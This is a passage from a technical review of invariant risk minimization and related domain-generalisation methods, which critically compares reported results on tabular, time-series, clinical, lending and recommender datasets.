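The reported spreads probably understate the uncertainty as well. Kolesnikov retrained the plain network on parts of the training data, again selecting on shifted validation data, and the out-of-distribution ranking on the ships kept changing:

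| Share of training data | Synthetic: ERM | Synthetic: IRM | Real: ERM | Real: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 969 | 1,032 | 1,978 | 1,737 |
| 66% | 1,043 | 965 | 1,760 | 1,912 |
| 100% | 932 | 934 | 1,576 | 1,782 |

On the synthetic data, IRM is 63 kW worse with a third of the rows and 78 kW better with two thirds, and both differences exceed the combined spread. It is hard to see why invariance would help only with two thirds of the rows.

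Having to use a neural network is not a disadvantage in Wild-Tab, unlike in TableShift. When models are selected on shifted data, CatBoost has a higher out-of-distribution error than the plain ERM network on all three datasets. Kolesnikov suggests this is because trees cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data.

### Time series in WOODS

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) tested IRM on time series in *WOODS*. Each recording can belong to one environment, such as the device that made it, or the environment can change within a recording, for example between day and night. In the second case, *WOODS* averages the loss over each environment's time steps and computes the penalty from those averages.

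Gagnon-Audet and colleagues have only one forecasting task among their ten datasets, predicting Australian electricity demand. They give no IRM result for it and say that IRM would need significant alterations for forecasting, so their evidence on IRM comes from classification. They did run REx and group DRO on the forecasting task, and neither improved on ERM.

On five real datasets, they held out each environment in turn. The table gives average accuracy in per cent under two selection rules. The first uses held-back data from the training environments. The second picks the settings by accuracy in the test environment, but uses the training environments to determine when to stop training.

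| Task | Environments | ERM, usual rule | IRM, usual rule | ERM, test data used | IRM, test data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages from brain recordings | Five machines | 62.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| Sleep stages from brain recordings | Four age groups | 67.3 | 62.7 | 68.5 | 64.3 |
| Imagined hand movements | Three research groups | 64.3 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Words in sign language | Five pairs of signers | 53.4 | 45.0 | 58.2 | 43.6 |
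| Physical activity from phones and watches | Five devices | 84.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 83.4 |

IRM is behind on every task under both rules, by 3.8 points on average under the first and 5.1 under the second. Choosing settings using the test environment made IRM work on Colored MNIST, but it doesn't help here.

IRM does help on the three artificial datasets, which copy the design of Colored MNIST, but only when test data is used to select the model. Under the usual selection rule, ERM and IRM are both about 10% accurate on all three. In one dataset, each signal combines a high frequency, in place of the digit, with a low frequency, in place of the colour. With test data used for selection, IRM reaches 58.8% on these signals and ERM 12.1%. On the other two datasets, which are video versions of the coloured digits, IRM reaches 52.7% and 50.6%, against about 30% for ERM. Guessing would give 50%, so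 on the videos IRM no longer relies on the colour but hasn't learned much about the digits.

The remaining dataset concerns emotions in acted conversations, with environments defined by how a speaker's emotion changes between utterances. When models are selected by average accuracy, IRM scores 55.9% in the worst environment and ERM scores 57.7%. When they are selected by worst-environment accuracy, IRM scores 58.9% there and ERM scores 56.3%. These differences are about the size of the reported errors.

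### Vibrations in new wells

IRM did better in a regression study from the drilling industry. A drill bit at the end of several kilometres of pipe can stick and then spin free at several times the speed of the motor at the surface, which damages equipment. Sensors near the bit can measure this motion but are expensive, so Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, tried to predict its severity from surface measurements. Their target is the stick-slip index, the difference between the bit's highest and lowest rotation speeds divided by its average speed. Dividing by the average already removes one difference in scale between wells.

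Each input is 60 seconds of readings, taken once per second, of quantities such as torque and weight on the bit. Each well is an environment. The training set has about 526,000 sequences from six wells, three of them in one field, and the test set has three wells from two other fields. All six training wells turn horizontal at depth, while two of the test wells are vertical, so drilling conditions really do differ between training and test.

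The baseline, trained by ERM, is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. The adversarial model is a version of DANN, with a second network trained to identify the well. The IRM model is the adversarial model without that second network. Yahia and colleagues tuned the architecture for the adversarial model, using wells held out from the six. For IRM they tried five penalty weights from 0.01 to 1,000 and kept 1, which gave the lowest prediction loss.

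They measured test error by dynamic time warping, which compares two series after stretching or compressing them in time, so a correct prediction that comes slightly early or late costs little. These are averages over five runs:

| Test well | Baseline | IRM | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (horizontal) | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| Second (vertical) | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| Third (vertical) | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

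IRM lowers the error by 8.4% on average, and the adversarial model lowers it by 10.8%. Yahia and colleagues also report that detection of severe stick-slip rises from 20% with the baseline to 60%, and that the adversarial model performs better than IRM at high index values.

IRM's gain may not come from the penalty. IRM's network has several fully connected layers after the LSTM, where the baseline has a single output unit. The comparison doesn't include the obvious control, which is the IRM network with a penalty weight of zero. The chosen weight of 1 is also light. If the network predicts the index directly and typical values are around 0.5, predictions that are 10% too high add 0.0025 to the squared error and 0.0030 to the penalty. IRM thus only about doubles the loss that ordinary training assigns to such an error.

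The study has more than 600,000 test sequences, but they come from three wells in two fields. With so many sequences, the error in each well can be estimated precisely, but not how much the gain would vary across other fields. The two vertical wells are in the same field, so together they add little more evidence than one would. Yahia and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. They also name faults that no penalty can correct, such as delays between surface and downhole data that give a sequence the wrong label, and vibrations that die out before they reach the surface.

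Yahia and colleagues retrained part of the baseline on the first 10% of each test well's labelled data, which took about a minute and a half. The baseline's errors fell to 0.110, 0.060 and 0.100, lower than IRM's on two wells and equal on the third. Retraining this way requires a downhole sensor for the start of each well, which is the expense the model was meant to avoid.

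## Hospital records and loan applications

Hospitals and lenders usually know which region, province or year each record comes from, and this information can serve as environment labels. IRM did worse than ordinary training on TableShift's health and income tasks, but the experimenters had selected models using data from the training environments, which doesn't suit IRM. Two hospital studies selected models using data closer to the test environment, and IRM still had no clear advantage on the real records.

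### Deaths in intensive care and chest X-rays

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) predicts which intensive care patients will die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours. The data cover 30,680 patients in 200 US hospitals, and about 11% of the patients died. The environments are regions, with the Midwest, the West and the Northeast used for training and the South for testing. Hospitals with no recorded region form a separate validation environment. The 123 hospitals in the training regions average only about 16 deaths each, too few to estimate a penalty for every hospital.

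A second task uses chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford for training, Bethesda for validation and Alicante in Spain for testing. The models detect either pneumonia alone or eight findings at once.

The researchers tried ten random settings for each method and repeated the whole search five times. They selected models either on held-back data from the training environments or on the validation environment, never on the test environment. The table gives the AUROC in the test environment. For the first task, this is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. The ± values are standard deviations over the five searches, not confidence intervals.

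| Task | ERM, selected on training environments | IRM, selected on training environments | ERM, selected on validation environment | IRM, selected on validation environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 ± 0.015 | 0.870 ± 0.011 | 0.871 ± 0.020 | 0.851 ± 0.018 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.857 ± 0.019 | 0.845 ± 0.014 | 0.846 ± 0.011 |
| Pneumonia | 0.718 ± 0.053 | 0.711 ± 0.076 | 0.697 ± 0.046 | 0.693 ± 0.029 |

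IRM has almost no room to improve on ERM in the intensive care task. A model trained only on patients from the South reaches an AUROC of 0.852, no better than ERM trained on the other regions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South is probably not out of distribution, and found that a larger penalty weight lowered the AUROC there.

The X-rays are a better test because a model trained on the Spanish images reaches 0.841 on pneumonia, 12 points above ERM. IRM closes none of that gap. However, the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues gives little reason to expect it to do so with only two training environments.

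### Shortcuts added to the hospital records

Zhang and colleagues then planted shortcuts in the intensive care data. One was an extra column that copied the label with errors. In its strongest version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation environment and 90% in the South. Another changed each patient's recorded weight by an amount that depended on the label, with the direction reversed in the South. A model that ignored the shortcut would score about 0.87.

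| Shortcut | ERM, selected on training environments | IRM, selected on training environments | ERM, selected on validation environment | IRM, selected on validation environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label copy, wrong 10% of the time on average | 0.305 ± 0.048 | 0.347 ± 0.041 | 0.678 ± 0.087 | 0.733 ± 0.016 |
| Label copy, wrong 30% of the time | 0.694 ± 0.034 | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.697 ± 0.045 | 0.748 ± 0.032 |
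| Label copy, wrong 50% of the time | 0.865 ± 0.012 | 0.862 ± 0.013 | 0.865 ± 0.013 | 0.868 ± 0.016 |
| Altered weight, moderate | 0.388 ± 0.047 | 0.386 ± 0.021 | 0.446 ± 0.139 | 0.463 ± 0.097 |
| Altered weight, strong | 0.209 ± 0.027 | 0.207 ± 0.020 | 0.492 ± 0.181 | 0.423 ± 0.181 |

IRM's largest gains are 0.055 and 0.051, both with the label copy and selection on the validation environment. With five repeats, these are about 1.4 and 2 standard errors, so they are suggestive at best. Changing the selection rule has a much larger effect, raising ERM's AUROC by 0.37 in the first row. The copy is useless in the validation environment, so the rule favours networks that rely on it less. But Zhang and colleagues built that environment to lie between the training and test environments, and a real hospital may not have such an environment.

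IRM does not reliably benefit from the altered weights. With only one spurious feature, three training regions should be enough under the linear theory, so a shortage of environments doesn't explain the failure.

In a third design, the researchers discarded records until gender predicted death. In the training regions, 60% to 80% of the men and 5% to 15% of the women died, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. When the researchers included the gender column and selected models on the training environments, ERM scored 0.652 and IRM 0.648. Without the column, the scores were 0.766 and 0.760. Removing the column therefore raised ERM's score by 11 points, whereas adding the IRM penalty did not raise it.

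This design also puts IRM at a disadvantage, for the same reason as the hospital notes whose sources had different positive rates. Discarding records changed the overall death rate to 32%, 45% and 38% in the training regions and 17% in the South, so IRM's constraint penalises relying on the vital signs as well as on gender.

### Intensive care from 2008 to 2019

Medical practice and record-keeping also change over time within one hospital. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* gives the example of a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic. Epic developed the model with data from 2013 to 2015, and it raised many false alarms at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019.

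Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested IRM on this kind of shift with records from one Boston hospital. They trained on patients from 2008–2010, 2011–2013 and 2014–2016, treating each year group as an environment, and tested on patients from 2017–2019. Four hours after admission to intensive care, the models predicted four outcomes: death within seven days, a stay of more than three further days, sepsis within seven days and invasive ventilation within 24 hours. Each year group has 9,000 to 10,300 patients, but fewer for the two tasks that exclude patients who already had the outcome.

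IRM did not make the models more robust. Guo and colleagues give one range of AUROC differences, from −0.003 to 0.050, for all the methods they compared with ERM, and the text has no separate interval for IRM. They don't state which sign favours ERM, but the 0.050 is presumably a loss relative to ERM, since they conclude that none of the methods improved robustness.

The comparison was fair to IRM in two respects. IRM used the network settings tuned for ERM but had an additional search over the penalty weight, and the validation patients came from 2014–2016, the group closest to the test period. For IRM and the related methods, that search tended to pick weights too small to affect training much, and larger weights didn't help. The near tie arose mainly because the selected IRM model was almost an ERM model.

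Newer data helped more. Training ERM on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised its AUROC in the test period by up to 0.049 (95% interval 0.041 to 0.057). Guo and colleagues illustrate the gain with a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. With an alarm set at 10% risk, the old model misses five of the 11 and raises 32 false alarms, while the retrained one misses three and raises 29. Training on data from the test period itself, 2017–2019, would have added up to another 0.071 to the AUROC (0.062 to 0.081).

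Part of the remaining gap may be impossible for any penalty to close. Many input columns record which drugs and laboratory tests a patient received. Guo and colleagues fixed the list of columns using the training data, so a drug or test code that first appeared in 2017 would have no column.

Other approaches may do better. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites work in which models pretrained on large collections of hospital records held up better over time, and a study in which domain generalisation methods helped predict readmissions of diabetic patients across hospitals. The latter isn't evidence for IRM's penalty in particular.

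### Car loans in Chinese provinces

A related method gave a more positive result on loans. In *LightMIRM*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) predicted defaults from 1.4 million records held by Chery FS, a Chinese car finance company. Each record has 210 features, and each province is an environment. They trained on loans from 2016 to 2019 and tested on 2020, so the test covers a later year but no new provinces.

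The model first trains gradient-boosted trees on the pooled data. It then records which leaf each applicant reaches in each tree, and a logistic regression predicts default from these leaves. This combines boosted trees with an invariance method, but the trees themselves come from ordinary training, and only the logistic regression uses the province labels.

The regression builds on meta-IRM, the method of Bae and colleagues, which has no scalar penalty. Meta-IRM tests each province's trial step on all the others, so the computation grows with the square of the number of provinces. LightMIRM instead measures the loss on one randomly chosen province and adds discounted losses stored from a few earlier steps. This cuts the time for one pass through the data from 6,124 to 520 seconds.

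The stored losses have no gradient, so they affect an update only through the extra term that penalises the spread of losses between provinces. Let $L_m$ be the new and stored losses combined for the trial step on province $m$, $\bar L$ their average over the $M$ provinces and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The gradient of the newest loss for that province then has weight

$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{L_m - \bar L}{M\sigma},$$

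where $\lambda$ here is the weight of the spread term. The update therefore pays more attention to provinces whose trial steps have recently led to high losses elsewhere.

The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who defaulted and those who didn't. A KS of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. AUC is the same measure as AUROC.

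| Method | KS in worst province | Mean KS | AUC in worst province | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.3887 | 0.5784 | 0.7438 | 0.8356 |
| ERM, fine-tuned for each province | 0.4144 | 0.5767 | 0.7483 | 0.8337 |
| Upsampling of small provinces | 0.3992 | 0.5781 | 0.7468 | 0.8330 |
| Group DRO | 0.3835 | 0.5615 | 0.7406 | 0.8253 |
| REx | 0.4000 | 0.5762 | 0.7471 | 0.8329 |
| Meta-IRM | 0.4069 | 0.5781 | 0.7460 | 0.8332 |
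| LightMIRM | 0.4183 | 0.5794 | 0.7518 | 0.8351 |

LightMIRM raises KS in the worst province by 0.030 over ERM but hardly changes the averages. Fine-tuning the ERM model for each province, which a lender can do where it already operates, achieves 87% of that gain. Jiang and colleagues don't include IRMv1, so their results don't show whether LightMIRM improves on it.

The gain is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues report no intervals, and the worst score over many provinces is noisy. If the worst province had 100 defaults in 2020, the standard error of its KS would be about 0.05, although comparing two models on the same borrowers cancels part of that error. Simplified versions of meta-IRM that sample 5, 10 or 20 provinces per step score 0.363, 0.367 and 0.408 in the worst province. The range of these scores is larger than the difference between LightMIRM and ERM.

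The test year may have influenced the choice of settings. Jiang and colleagues describe no separate validation year, and they plot test scores during training. They use five stored losses, the number that gave the highest worst-province KS in a similar plot. If that plot also uses the 2020 loans, as seems likely, the test data helped them choose a setting that ERM doesn't have. It is also unclear from the paper whether they gave ERM the same amount of tuning.

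When Chery FS ran LightMIRM alongside its existing model, the share of bad debt fell from 2.09% to 0.73%. This drop doesn't show that invariance helped, because adding a second model that can reject applicants will usually reduce bad debt, and the existing model was not an ERM version of the same system.

The lender, Chery's finance company, also had a stake in the study. It funded the work, which Jiang did there, and it employs Yansong Wang. Its trade-secret rules required the experiments to run on its own computers, so outsiders probably can't repeat the comparison on the same loans.

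### Three penalties in a shopping recommender

The loan study leaves out the scalar penalty, but *RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it directly with alternatives in online shopping. The system recommends products using records of what people viewed, put in their carts and bought. The study treats each kind of behaviour as an environment and tries three invariance penalties, keeping the rest of the system the same. The table gives the percentage of users whose latest purchase, held back for testing, was among the top ten recommendations.

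| Dataset | No penalty | "IRMv1" | "IRMv2" | REx | REx, without contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 13.21 | 14.56 | 13.89 | 14.62 | 10.89 |
| TMall | 13.60 | 14.11 | 13.04 | 15.49 | 10.83 |
| Beibei | 8.71 | 9.13 | 9.02 | 9.24 | 6.67 |

REx ranks first on all three datasets, but its lead over "IRMv1" is about 0.1 points or less on two of them. "IRMv2" doesn't substantially beat training without a penalty on TMall, although Cai and colleagues claim that every variant does.

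The labels are in quotation marks because they don't match the original definitions. In the paper's formulas, "IRMv1" has a trainable classifier, while "IRMv2" fixes it at 1, as Arjovsky and colleagues do in the original IRMv1. If the code follows the formulas, the original scalar penalty came last of the three on every dataset, and on TMall it did worse than using no penalty.

Cai and colleagues don't describe how they tuned the weight of each penalty, and a weight that suits REx could easily be wrong for the other two. The contrastive part of the system, which makes the representations of one user's different behaviours more similar, contributes more than any penalty. Removing it lowers the hit rate by 26% to 30%, while removing the REx penalty lowers it by 6% to 12%.

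The ranking also does not show which penalty works best in a new environment, because the test uses the same users and purchases are already one of the training environments. The environments also have different labels, since a person may view a product many times without wanting to buy it. A predictor that gives the same probability for viewing and buying would not be useful, but the mismatch is less serious here because the system only has to rank products.

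On TMall, the cart data were nearly useless, with 1,996 cart events compared with 287,158 purchases. Leaving out the cart data raised the full system's hit rate from 15.49% to 18.95%, a larger gain than any of the three penalties gave.
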